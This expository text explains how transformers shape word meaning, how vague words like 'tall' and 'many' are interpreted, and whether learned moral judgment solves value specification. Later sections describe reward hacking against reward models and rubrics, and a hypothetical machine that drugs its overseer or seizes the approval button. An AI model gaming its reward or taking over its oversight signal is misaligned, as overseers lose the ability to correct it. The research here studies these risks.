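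Suppose the vectors have only two dimensions, one that is high for words about tools and one that is high for words about people. "Knife" is (3, 0) and "friend" is (0, 3). "Good" occurs about equally often with both kinds of word, so its vector is (1, 1). A simple way to represent a phrase is to add its vectors, which gives (4, 1) for "good knife" and (1, 4) for "good friend". "Good" contributes the same (1, 1) to each, even though it means something like "sharp" for a knife and "loyal" for a friend. A single vector for "good" can record what its uses have in common, which is roughly approval, and an average of everything else. Adding vectors also ignores word order.

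### How attention works

Guarini's recurrent network already took context into account, but such networks often have trouble relating words that are far apart. They also must process words one at a time, which makes training on very large amounts of text slow. In 2017, Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, which avoids both problems with a procedure called self-attention.

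Self-attention replaces each word's embedding with a weighted mixture of information from all the words in the text. It first multiplies the embedding by three grids of trained weights to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The queries and keys determine how much each word matters to each other word, and the values hold what each word contributes. The rest takes four steps:

1. Multiply the numbers in the word's query by the matching numbers in another word's key and add the products. Do this for every word in the text, including the word itself.
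2. Divide each of these scores by √d, where d is the length of the keys, so that long vectors do not produce enormous scores.
3. Raise e to the power of each score and divide by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. This is the softmax function.
4. Multiply each word's value by its weight from step 3 and add up the results.

With all the queries, keys and values stacked in grids Q, K and V, the whole procedure is

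Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

We can work through an example with the sentences "The knife is good" and "The friend is good", using the vectors given above. For simplicity, we ignore "the" and "is" and assume the three grids leave every vector unchanged, so each word's query, key and value all equal its embedding. Here d is 2, and √2 is about 1.41.

| New embedding for "good" | "The knife is good" | "The friend is good" |
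|---|---|---|
| Score with itself | (1×1 + 1×1) / 1.41 = 1.41 | (1×1 + 1×1) / 1.41 = 1.41 |
| Score with the noun | (1×3 + 1×0) / 1.41 = 2.12 | (1×0 + 1×3) / 1.41 = 2.12 |
| Weights after softmax | 0.33 and 0.67 | 0.33 and 0.67 |
| Weighted sum | 0.33×(1, 1) + 0.67×(3, 0) | 0.33×(1, 1) + 0.67×(0, 3) |
| Result | (2.34, 0.33) | (0.33, 2.34) |

"Good" starts as (1, 1) in both sentences but ends with a very different embedding in each. The same calculation hardly changes "knife", which goes from (3, 0) to (2.97, 0.01), because its score with itself is three times its score with "good".

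In this example, "good" only moves towards its noun. A trained model can do better because it learns the three grids. It could, for instance, give "knife" a value vector that adds sharpness to "good" and leaves out the handle. An encoder model processes the whole text at once, so "good" can draw on "knife" whichever word comes first. In a decoder model, which predicts text word by word, each word can use only the words before it, so the model has to combine the two meanings in "a good knife" when it reaches "knife".

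### What layers and a long context add

A transformer runs many copies of this procedure, called heads, side by side, each with its own trained grids. It combines their outputs, passes them through a small network, and feeds the result into another layer of heads. According to Grindrod, the smaller version of BERT, a Google encoder model from 2018, has 12 layers of 12 heads, and OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96 layers of 96 heads.

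Repeated layers let words influence each other indirectly. In "Ana borrowed a knife from her neighbour, and she told him it was good", "it" can take in information from "knife" in one layer, and "good" can take in that information from "it" in the next. The model also adds a position vector to each word's starting embedding, so word order now makes a difference.

The same procedure applies to everything in the context window, the text that the model can process at once, which now runs to many thousands of words. If a conversation begins with a nursery manager asking for knives that four-year-olds can use to cut bananas, the embedding of "good" can reflect that, so that a good knife is a blunt one. A stated instruction, such as "by 'recent' I mean the last thirty days", works in the same way. A transformer can therefore take the setting from the text, without the hand-written microtheory that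 Cyc needed for each setting. But a definition in the text is only one of many influences on the transformer's result, whereas a microtheory's statements were binding within it.

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, compared two ways of measuring how similar concepts are in Pythia, a family of decoder models. For the first, they generated 400 sentences mentioning each concept, found the units whose activity distinguished those sentences from 1,000 others, and counted two concepts as similar if they shared many of these units. On 1,000 pairs of words, this measure correlated with people's similarity ratings at 0.79 in the largest model, while agreement among people was 0.84. The second method, which used last-layer embeddings of single words, reached a correlation of at most 0.25.

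Sentences show whether "apple" means the fruit or the company, so context probably explains part of the gap. It may not explain all of it, because the first measure also uses hundreds of sentences per concept and units from the whole network.

### Does a word keep a meaning of its own?

If attention changes every word in every sentence, it is unclear whether a word still has a meaning apart from its uses. Philosophers argued about this for human language long before transformers. Suppose someone paints a plant's brown leaves green. "The leaves are green" seems true if she says it to a photographer who needs a green background, but false if she says it to a botanist. Contextualists conclude that context can affect what any expression contributes to what a speaker says. Radical contextualists add that a word's fixed meaning alone is never enough to form part of a true or false claim. Semantic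 minimalists reply that each sentence has a constant literal meaning, even if speakers usually use it to communicate something else.

Grindrod asks which of these theories a transformer implements. The argument assumes that transformers do interpret sentences and that the final embeddings hold the interpretation. The design doesn't limit which words attention can change, or how, so a word almost never comes through unchanged, which supports contextualism. But each word enters the first layer with the same starting embedding every time, and Grindrod argues that this embedding already works as a meaning. In BERT, the nearest neighbours of "horse" include "horses", "dog", "cattle" and "cow". Other researchers have used Word2vec vectors as a transformer's starting embeddings and found that it classified documents just as accurately. This counts against radical contextualism and is closer to what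 minimalists expect.

Minimalists also hold that a whole sentence has a constant meaning, and a transformer does not obviously give it one. The embeddings for "Birds fly" change if the sentence before it is "London is the capital of England". Grindrod therefore places the transformer between the two camps.

A related dispute concerns polysemy, where one word has several related senses. For example, "book" means a physical object when a book falls on someone's toe, but a text when a book is heartbreaking. One theory is that people store a core meaning and modify it for each use. Another is that the uses fill a continuous region of meanings and need no core. Grindrod thinks a transformer combines both ideas, because it modifies a word's single starting embedding and the results can fall anywhere in a region.

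A drawback is that transformers start with a single embedding for each word, even when its meanings are unrelated. In BERT, the neighbours of "rock" include "stone" and "boulder" but also "pop" and "punk", so its starting embedding seems to lie between geology and music. "Fair" presumably starts as a similar mixture of its meanings in "fair trial", "fair hair" and "village fair".

Grindrod's claim that starting and final embeddings are the same type of object rests partly on their having the same number of dimensions, which is weak evidence. Designers need equal lengths to stack the layers, and two lists of 768 numbers can represent quite different things. The nearest neighbours are better evidence. Grindrod also allows that a transformer may only be a model of how interpretation could work, which leaves open how people do it. For value words, the argument suggests that a machine needs neither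 a definition of "fair" nor a complete list of its senses, as long as attention changes the starting embedding in the right way.

### Inferring the threshold for "tall"

To check whether a model adjusts a word's meaning correctly, researchers need an account of how people do it. Linguists have a fairly precise account for gradable words, such as "tall" and "many", which apply above some threshold on a scale. On this account, listeners infer the threshold from a comparison class, the group the speaker is using for comparison.

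In the best-known version, by Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman, listeners consider what a helpful speaker would say. As a simplified example, suppose that 20% of the men in a town are 165 centimetres tall, 40% are 175, 30% are 185 and 10% are 195. The threshold for "tall" is equally likely to be any of these heights. If it were 165, the word would be true of everyone, so nobody would bother to use it. If it were 195, the word would be informative but rarely true. Assume that a speaker who could truthfully call a man tall does so with a probability equal to the share of men the word rules out. For each threshold, the chance of hearing "tall" is this probability multiplied by the share of men the word is true of. Dividing each result by the sum of all four (0.49) gives the probability of that threshold once someone has said "tall".

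| Threshold | Share it is true of | Share it rules out | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 165 cm | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 175 cm | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 185 cm | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| 195 cm | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

A man of 175 centimetres is tall only if the threshold is 175 or lower, so the probability that he is tall is 0.33. For a man of 185 it is 0.82, and for a man of 195 it is 1. If the comparison class is instead a basketball league in which every height is 20 centimetres greater, the probability falls to 0.33 for the man of 195 and to 0 for the man of 185. Lewis and Lawry had also treated a grade as uncertainty about a hidden cut-off, but someone had to supply that uncertainty, whereas here it follows from the heights in the comparison class.

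The account suggests that a vague word can have a constant meaning even though its threshold moves. *How many manys?* reports that a single fixed setting for "many", applied to people's varying expectations about quantity, can explain their judgments, although models with more than one setting may fit slightly better. Listeners must also decide which comparison class the speaker means. "Big" said of a Great Dane could mean big for a dog or for a Great Dane. Tessler, Tsvilodub and colleagues study how people choose in *Informational goals, sentence structure, and comparison class inference*.

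Time words follow a similar pattern. Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues (2025), in *A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials*, used 16,800 ratings of how well "just", "recently", "some time ago" and "long time ago" fit six events, from brushing one's teeth to getting married. Their model gives each event a time scale σ, which is about 16 hours for brushing teeth and 4.4 years for marriage. It converts the time t since the event into x = ½(1 + erf(t/(σ√2))), which rises from 0.5 towards 1 as t increases. Each time word has its own curve over x, which is the same for every event. For "recently", the curve is exp(−½((x − 0.45)/0.09)²).

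By this formula, "recently" fits brushing one's teeth an hour ago to degree 0.70, but six hours ago only to degree 0.08. It fits a wedding six months ago to degree 0.57. The model predicts the ratings about as well as a separate curve for each pair of event and word, but uses 14 fitted numbers instead of 48.

Linguists call words like "tall" relative because their standard depends on the group being compared. The standard for absolute words like "straight" depends much less on the group. Some value words are relative. A gift of £50 is generous from a student but stingy from a millionaire. "Cruel" probably isn't relative, since a guard who beats prisoners weekly is still cruel in a prison where most guards beat them daily. A machine that treated every value word as relative would fail to recognise cruelty that was common enough.

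### Do language models shift thresholds as people do?

Language models learn rough default thresholds without being explicitly taught them. In *From Word Models to World Models* (2023), a model that translated sentences into program code turned "only a few" into "three or fewer", even though the researchers had given it no examples of such phrases. Experiments comparing models with people have found larger differences between the two.

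Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Models of Distributional Semantics?*, asked people and 15 models questions such as whether many balls are yellow if 234 out of 500 are. The proportion people required for "many" stayed about the same whatever the total, but for most of the models it fell as the total rose, as if the number of yellow balls also mattered. A fixed threshold of 50 yellow balls, for example, would be 50% of 100 balls but only 5% of 1,000. "Many" can also mean a large number, so this reading is defensible, but people didn't use it here. The models' answers were closer to people's on "more than half", which has an exact definition, than on "many" and "few". This surprised the researchers, because linguists had expected systems that learn from usage to be best at vague words.

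Models show a similar bias towards definitions in their use of "most". *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people used "most" most often for proportions of 91 to 100%, while models trained to follow instructions used it most often for 51 to 60%. The models' range fits the textbook meaning, "more than half", but a person told that most of the guests have left would rarely take that to mean 55%. The models also used "many" for a narrower range of proportions than people did. Models that reason before they answer ranked the words in roughly the same order as people, but their use of the words varied between languages, while people's did not.

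Pictures provide context that a sentence may leave out. In *VAQUUM*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025) collected 20,300 ratings from 203 people of statements such as "There are many horses in the image", for 1,089 photographs. The number of objects affected the ratings most, but people also accepted "many" more readily for kinds of objects that are large in real life. The researchers then measured the probability that five fairly small models assigned to each statement as a description of the picture. For "many", the best model's probabilities correlated with people's ratings at 0.52, and the worst model's at −0.17. For "few", no model exceeded 0.34. The resemblance to people also disappeared when the question changed from "How would you describe the amount" of the objects to "How would you describe the image?", though a stable concept of "many" should be less sensitive to that change.

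Scores on vague questions can make models look worse than they are. *TRAVELER* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on lists of household events, with questions such as whether Tom had eaten risotto "a long time ago". The models averaged 0.84 on questions with explicit dates and 0.39 on questions with vague time words. But the score for a vague answer is the probability that people would accept it. If people accept "a long time ago" for a risotto eaten last week with probability 0.75, even the best answer scores only 0.75. The models also had to search lists of up to 100 events, and their scores fell on all types of question as the lists grew. The low average is therefore weak evidence of how well they handled "a long time ago". The models were also well out of date by 2026.

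None of these tests required a model to act on a vague word. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, did this with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, in 6,620 runs. The model received requests for architects to spend "slightly", "substantially" or "drastically" more time on innovation, and had to set the percentage. Ten such words produced only five different typical amounts:

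- "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50%.
- "Moderately" gave 45%, less than "slightly".
- "Drastically" and "dramatically" gave 70%.

When the request included the current percentage, that number usually affected the new setting more than the word did. At 0 or 5%, strong words led to settings about 40 points higher than weak ones. At 75%, all ten words led to 80%. At 89%, the model took no action in 121 of 300 runs. It always acted on the weaker words, but several of the stronger ones never produced a change.

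Some of this is sensible, since a share capped at 100% has less room for a drastic increase from 75% than from 5%. Giving "slightly" and "substantially" the same result is harder to defend, because 77% and 90% were both available. Tabach tested only one model and no people, so we don't know how far the model departs from human practice. The experiment does show that a model can distinguish two words in one situation and treat them the same in another, which would matter if the phrases were "slightly risky" and "seriously risky".

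### Missing context and misused context

Attention can draw only on what is in the context window and what the weights retain from training. Someone who asks whether a staircase is safe may not mention that a toddler lives in the house, though a friend standing in the hall would notice the toys. Much of what determines the meaning of "safe" or "rude" never reaches a language model, including who else is in the room, the speaker's tone, and what the speaker and listener said to each other yesterday. Adding attention heads cannot recover this information, but a clarifying question to the user could.

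A model that is given context may not use it well. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether GPT-5 could tell if "they" referred to one person or several in text from Reddit, a discussion site. In one version, the model could look up the discussion around each item, and when it did, its accuracy fell from 94% to 84%. It looked up the discussion for 28 of the 34 items that depended on it, but also for 78 that didn't, and the extra material seems to have caused errors.

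People also use context to add conclusions that a sentence does not strictly imply. On hearing "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you £5", most people conclude that they will get nothing if they don't mow it. They draw no such conclusion from "If it's a dog, it's an animal", because they know that other things, such as cats, are animals too. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how 313 people and 25 models interpreted conditionals in four languages. People consistently adjusted their interpretation to the context. The models were reliable on the literal logic but much less consistent about the added conclusions, and some read every "if" as "if and only if". Told by a hospital, "If a patient asks for her diagnosis, give it to her", such a model would withhold the diagnosis from a patient who was too frightened to ask.

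## Whether learned moral judgment solves the specification problem, from 2021

The value specification problem began to look easier once language models could judge ordinary situations sensibly. If a model ranks outcomes roughly as people do, its makers might use it as the function that Yudkowsky thought nobody could write by hand. Since 2021, researchers have built models for this purpose, argued about whether general models already work for it, and measured what happens when a program optimises against learned judgments.

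### Delphi

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI put a program called Delphi online. Visitors typed in an act and received a short moral verdict. "Helping a friend" produced "it's good", and "helping a friend spread fake news" produced "it's bad".

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, built a system called Delphi from a transformer with 11 billion weights that Google had trained on general text. They used a version with further training on common-sense questions, because judging whether to let a child touch a socket with a coin requires knowing what electricity does. They then trained it to predict people's verdicts on everyday situations, using 1.7 million judgments, mostly from crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay.

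On examples kept out of training, Delphi was right 92.8% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-3 60.2%. A later paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports that GPT-3 reached 82.8% when its prompt included sample answers, and that GPT-4 reached 79.5% without any. For the comparison with GPT-3, three crowdworkers judged whether each verdict was plausible, and the majority decided. This test is lenient where opinion is divided, since "it's rude" and "it's fine" may both seem plausible. The comparison also favours Delphi, which had trained on examples of the same kind. But Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the examples, fewer than 2,000, so the underlying model had probably learned most of what the easy cases required before training on any of these judgments.

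Delphi also adjusted to context without a written list of exceptions. It judged killing a bear "wrong", killing a bear to save a child "okay", and killing a bear to please a child "wrong". Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations in which added details could change the verdict. Delphi's verdicts always shifted in the same direction as people's, and the size of the shift matched 74.5% of the time.

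Delphi was less reliable when small changes in the input should have made little or no difference. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi called spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children "reasonable", $15,000 and $15 million both "okay", and only $15 billion "wasteful". Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us* reports that it called becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". Visitors soon found phrasings that led Delphi to give racist verdicts or approve of genocide, and a disclaimer appeared on the website within days.

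Jiang and colleagues later tested how adding one word changed Delphi's judgments. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people to get 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected about 105 of them (1.3%). When the wording was changed from "have the right" to "should have the right", it rejected about 16 (0.2%). The original wording can also be read as a claim about how the world is, and in some places poor people can't exercise the right. Some of the rejections may therefore have been reasonable as descriptions, but someone who wanted a moral judgment could not tell whether Delphi's answer was a judgment or a description.

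Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, objected to the whole project. Delphi's makers called it descriptive, meaning that it predicts people's judgments without endorsing them. Talat and colleagues replied that a program that returns "it's wrong" for a new case is in effect prescribing what people should do. A survey can show that people disagree, but a single verdict hides it. Suppose 60% of people think an act acceptable and 40% think it wrong. If three people chosen at random vote on the label, it will be "acceptable" about 65% of the time and "wrong" about 35% of the time, and neither label shows that people disagreed.

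They also found that some of Delphi's judgments were not moral ones. For example, it judged drinking soy milk with a soy allergy to be "bad", which is medical advice. The descriptions gave little context, and where the original collections reported who the annotators were, most were white and lived in North America. Their deepest objection is that people arrive at moral views through argument and dissent, which an average of present opinion cannot replace. Many reforms were unpopular before most people supported them.

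Jiang and colleagues concede much of this in their 2025 paper. They describe the crowdworkers as mainly educated, white and American, and report that Delphi wrongly called eating with the left hand in India "normal". They also say Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. But they defend learning from examples, arguing that it relies less on the researchers' own moral views than choosing a set of principles would. They take this idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for patterns in many people's moral judgments. Rawls later added that principles of justice must correct prejudices that most people share.

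They tried two such corrections. In one, they collected new judgments on 78,131 queries from Delphi's public website, many of them about race, gender and other identities. After training on these, the model rejected 0.7% of the statements about rights in their original wording and 0.1% when they were worded with "should". In the other, they combined Delphi's verdicts on a situation and its parts with hand-written rules such as "do not kill", and used a program to find the verdict that produced the fewest contradictions. This raised accuracy by 3.7% on queries designed to make Delphi err, such as committing genocide to create jobs, but lowered it by 2.0% on ordinary examples.

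Talat and colleagues are right that predicting the majority's verdict does not settle a moral dispute. But part of the specification problem is ruling out outcomes that almost everyone would reject, such as a rescue that blows up the building, and a model that predicts average opinion could do that.

### Barnett's argument

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could discuss moral cases at length even though it was a general model. Later that year, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that its success should make people at MIRI more optimistic. His argument has five steps:

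1. MIRI treated two problems as hard: writing a function that ranks outcomes as people do, and making a machine pursue it. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the story of Mickey Mouse, who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and ends up with a flooded room. Soares's first explanation was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about.
2. The function only has to be about as good as an ordinary person's judgment. Yudkowsky's essay on the burning building asked for the judgments that the device's owner would make, not those of a perfect moralist.
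3. Understanding values is not enough to provide such a function, because a machine that understands them might lie or stay silent. The function must give its rankings openly when someone asks.
4. GPT-4 does this in text, nearly as well as an average person. It also usually does what people intended rather than what they literally said.
5. An adequate function therefore looks easier to obtain than MIRI had suggested.

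Barnett thinks the complexity of value shows only that machines must learn values, because programmers cannot write them into code by hand. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values or that the specification problem is completely solved.

The fourth step is an empirical claim, which Barnett supports mainly with everyday experience of GPT-4. The model scored 79.5% in the Delphi experiment, a partial check which suggests that it was good but not exceptional at predicting American crowdworkers' judgments. A fairer test of Barnett's claim would compare GPT-4's accuracy with how well one crowdworker predicts the others.

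In what he admits is a caricature, Barnett summarises the usual reply from Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger as saying that the hard part was always making a machine care about human values, not understanding them. Soares had written that most of the problem is directing a powerful mind towards any goal at all, rather than choosing the goal. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected language ability like GPT-4's to arrive before machines matched people in general science. Barnett suspects that this expectation made specification look harder, because a machine that understood English only at the last moment could do little to help specify its own goals.

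Barnett replies that he agrees about understanding but is arguing about specification. He points out that the genie in Bensinger's essay pursues its programmed goal exactly, so its programmers' mistake was giving it the wrong goal. A function that ranked outcomes correctly would prevent that mistake, even if it were still hard to make a machine pursue the function.

In a later exchange, Yudkowsky objected that nobody can connect a function to a machine directly, because the function has to take some physical form. If that form is a person who presses a button to approve good outcomes, a machine that experiments may discover that it can also get the button pressed by drugging the person or building a robot to seize the button. Barnett was more optimistic that supervisors would stay in control. He argued that judging a result is usually easier than producing it, and that tools without goals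 of their own can help people judge.

They also disagree about how much the complexity of value matters. One version of the pessimistic argument is that developers barely control which goals training gives a machine, and that training favours simple goals, so a goal as complex as human values is unlikely to emerge. But if developers had no control at all, a particular simple goal would be nearly as unlikely. A random string of 50 binary digits would match a goal that takes 50 digits to write down about once in 10¹⁵ tries. Complexity matters most if developers can give a machine a simple goal but not a detailed one. Language models are evidence against that too, because training already makes them compute very detailed functions. It remains uncertain whether training can make such a function govern what a machine does.

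Much of the dispute depends on what counts as a solution. Barnett describes the value specification problem both as finding a function that matches ordinary people's verdicts and as finding one that a machine can safely optimise. GPT-4 is good evidence that the first is possible, but it does not show that the second is. Defenders of MIRI's position argue that people's answers to moral questions are only a proxy for what they value, and that a strong optimiser would exploit the difference, as the machine in the earlier example did by using electrodes to raise its happiness score. Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand better than human judgment, but an average person picking the best of a million plans might also approve a terrible one that looked good.

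### Optimising against a learned judge

Developers already optimise against learned judgments when they train language models. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score each answer. If answers a and b score r(a) and r(b), the standard formula for the probability that people prefer a to b is 1/(1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))). People should prefer an answer that scores 2 to one that scores 1 about 73% of the time. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. A simpler method, best-of-N, generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

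Researchers measure the strength of this optimisation by how far it shifts the distribution of answers from the original model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, K. For best-of-N, K is usually calculated as ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.4 for the best of 10 answers and 8.0 for the best of 8,192.

In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens as K grows. They used one reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people and trained other reward models on its preferences. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the gold score first rises in proportion to √K and then stalls or falls. For best-of-N, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with the formula √K(α − β√K). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain is 0.75 for the best of about 6 answers, peaks at 1 for the best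 of about 150, and falls back to 0.75 for the best of 22,000.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a simple model of the decline, in which a judge's score is the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Suppose ordinary answers have a quality of at most 7, and the judge scores them correctly. One answer in 1,000 has a quality of only 4, but its confident tone adds 5 to its score, for a total of 9. The highest-scoring of 10 answers will be one of these bad ones about 1% of the time. The highest-scoring of 8,192 will almost always be one, even though the judge scores about 99.9% of answers correctly.

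Training the reward model on more comparisons helps, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues derive a limit on the gain that grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of K and log M, where M is the number of comparisons. They tested this with reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, choosing among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Using √(log M) alone, 500 times as much data raises the limit by only about 40%, and doubling the limit set by 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion comparisons.

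The formula also implies that developers should increase K only about as fast as log M, because optimising further brings no benefit or does harm. The pattern roughly held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. However, the gold standard was a language model with 70 billion weights, so the experiment shows how well small models can stand in for a larger one. Human preferences may be harder to learn, because people partly disagree about what makes an answer good, and more data won't remove that disagreement.

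Increasing model size has mixed effects. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) collects the evidence, including Gao's finding that larger reward models lead to higher gold scores. It also cites work in which more capable agents often exploited a badly specified reward, scoring higher on it but doing worse at the real task. Gao and colleagues found that the size of the model being trained made little difference, but they tried only two sizes.

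Reward models output only a number, whereas Barnett proposed asking a capable model questions in words. Rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for a good answer, test his idea more closely. A language model checks an answer against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the scores of the judge used in training with those of a stronger judge. Over time, the training judge's scores kept rising, while the stronger judge's scores peaked and then fell. On a set of difficult health questions, the gap between them grew from 29% to as much as 44%. On a set of research questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. If the training judge had merely been too generous, it would have inflated every score by about the same amount, which would not explain the fall.

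The stronger judge in such experiments is usually a language model too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared three judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, with human graders in medicine and science. Each model agreed with the human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other. Models like these are therefore reasonable substitutes for human graders in those fields, though perhaps less so for judgments of fairness or respect.

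Developers can reduce the problem by limiting K, combining several reward models, or retraining the reward model on new human feedback, though *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that each round of retraining brings a smaller gain. *Rubric Dropout* removes some criteria at random at each training step, so that the model never optimises the same list twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training begins. All of these methods rely on people noticing that the scores are wrong or on limiting the optimisation beforehand.

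*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a theoretical paper by Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy, is much more pessimistic. They give conditions under which almost any objective that evaluates an agent only by the outcomes it produces leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, whether programmers wrote the objective by hand or a machine learned it from data. Avoiding this would take a prohibitively large amount of information about what people want, so they conclude that developers must limit what the agent can do.

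This is close to a formal version of Yudkowsky's argument, and it applies to learned functions as well as hand-written ones. The declines in the experiments are far milder, and nobody knows when a real system would become capable enough to meet the paper's conditions. But the experiments are evidence against treating a model's good verdicts on ordinary cases as a safe target for unlimited optimisation. Barnett's claim that such verdicts are now easy to obtain does not depend on whether they are a safe target.

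### Deep values and surface features

A learned judge can also be wrong before anyone optimises against it, if it has picked up the wrong feature of its examples. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, give the example of an assistant whose user keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the options, all of whom happen to be in family medicine. The assistant might learn that the user values having a say in her treatment, or it might just recommend more family doctors.

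The benchmark tests how a model resolves this ambiguity. The model first receives 5, 20 or 40 examples in which a user chooses between two AI tools. The chosen tool always has the same value, such as avoiding harm, and the same surface feature, such as formal language. The rejected tool might favour justice and use informal language. The test question then swaps the surface features, so the tool that avoids harm is informal and the one that favours justice is formal. The model must predict which one the user would choose. The values include six of the moral duties W. D. Ross listed.

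Nine models gave about 105,000 answers. The models followed the value 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4.1 mini had the lowest rate, at 23%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash the highest, at 40%. More examples made almost no difference, and the larger model of a pair did slightly worse in three of five comparisons. Among individual values, models followed tradition 51% of the time and universalism, which includes concern for all people, 42% of the time.

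A low rate may not be a mistake, because the examples fit both rules equally well. Some users do care more about formal language than about the values in the test, and a sensible assistant might ask which mattered. Ashkinaze and colleagues therefore also told the models explicitly to follow the underlying value, but the average rose only to 33%. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, perhaps because their reasoning often mentioned the surface features.

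The models did well on a different task, in which the researchers told them which values the options expressed. They therefore seem to recognise the values but have trouble inferring from a series of choices which one the user cares about. We don't know how well people would make this inference, because both groups tested knew the relevant values in advance. One group, which knew the user's preferred value, predicted the intended choice in 91% of 200 trials. The other matched the options to their descriptions with 98% accuracy.

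All nine models date from April 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The test also used examples in a prompt, where the value and the surface feature always occurred together. A reward model learns from many thousands of comparisons, some of which will separate the two. The result is still a reason for caution about learning values from choices alone, and the models did better when someone named the value in words.

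### Ordinary meaning in a written constitution

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that it uses in training its Claude models. Anthropic includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to create biological weapons, but mostly explains values in words and asks the model to use judgment. It does not define words such as "good", "wise" and "ethical". It says it generally means whatever these words ordinarily mean, and leaves open the philosophical question of what that is. It reasons that people can try to be good without first answering that question, and that Claude can too.

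In Cyc, the word "ethical" would have had no meaning until someone wrote axioms for it. A language model has already learned a great deal about how people use the word, so the instruction to be ethical can be short. Relying on the word's ordinary meaning also avoids some problems with rules. For example, a rule to always recommend professional help would apply even when someone only wanted to talk about a bad day.

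Oliver Klingefjord, a researcher at the Meaning Alignment Institute, objects that such words leave unclear when and how they apply. Suppose a man asks a model what it thinks of a novel his dying father has just written, and the novel is poor. Honesty and compassion both matter here, but the words don't determine whether compassion should change only the tone of the answer or also which faults it mentions. Two readers of the same constitution could defend opposite answers, which makes it hard to check whether the model has followed the text.

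In 2024, Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed a more specific format. They asked people what they would pay attention to to choose well in a particular situation, and recorded the answers as descriptions of values. For the father's novel, a description might mention what he hopes to hear and whether he still has time to revise. Such a description gives a model more information than the word "compassion" does, and gives other people something definite to accept or reject.

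The objection is weaker for clear cases. Part of knowing what "cruel" means is knowing many of the situations in which people use the word, so a model that has learned this does not need a list of them. Anthropic's document also does more than name values, since it discusses how to weigh them against each other. More detailed guidance has drawbacks too. It contains more vague words and needs exceptions, and the experiments with rubrics show that a model can learn to meet written criteria while its answers get worse.

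Klingefjord's point is strongest when people ordinarily use a word in different ways. The sister who nursed her parents and the sister who wants equal shares both use "fair" in an ordinary sense. A model recommending how to divide the inheritance can't get the answer from the word's meaning, so its recommendation will depend on other parts of its training. More detailed guidance could make that choice explicit, but whoever writes it would still have to decide what to recommend.

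## Whether language models grasp what is typical and what is normal, from 2021

An instruction to be "ethical" in the ordinary sense works only if a model understands the word much as people do. That means agreeing with people on clear cases, and knowing that some cases are better examples than others and that behaviour normal in one place can be odd in another. Since 2021, researchers have tested whether language models learn this from text, and their results depend a good deal on how they pose the question.

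### Typicality in the probabilities of words

Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021) made the first direct test in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* They took 565 items that Rosch's students had rated and measured the probability each model gave to "bird" after "A robin is a", "A penguin is a" and so on. Better examples tended to get higher probabilities, but the rank correlations with Rosch's ratings were only 0.24 to 0.41. Larger models mostly did better. A program that only counted sequences of up to five words in Wikipedia did about as well as several of the smaller networks. "A robin is a bird" is five words long, so memorised phrases could explain much of the small networks' success.

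People are more willing to conclude that all birds have an unfamiliar property after learning that robins have it than after learning that penguins do. In their second test, Misra and colleagues used invented properties to look for the same pattern in language models, measuring the probability the models assigned to "All birds can dax" after "Robins can dax". The match with typicality was again modest. They concluded that text alone is not enough to learn typicality, which was a strong conclusion to draw from the small models of the time.

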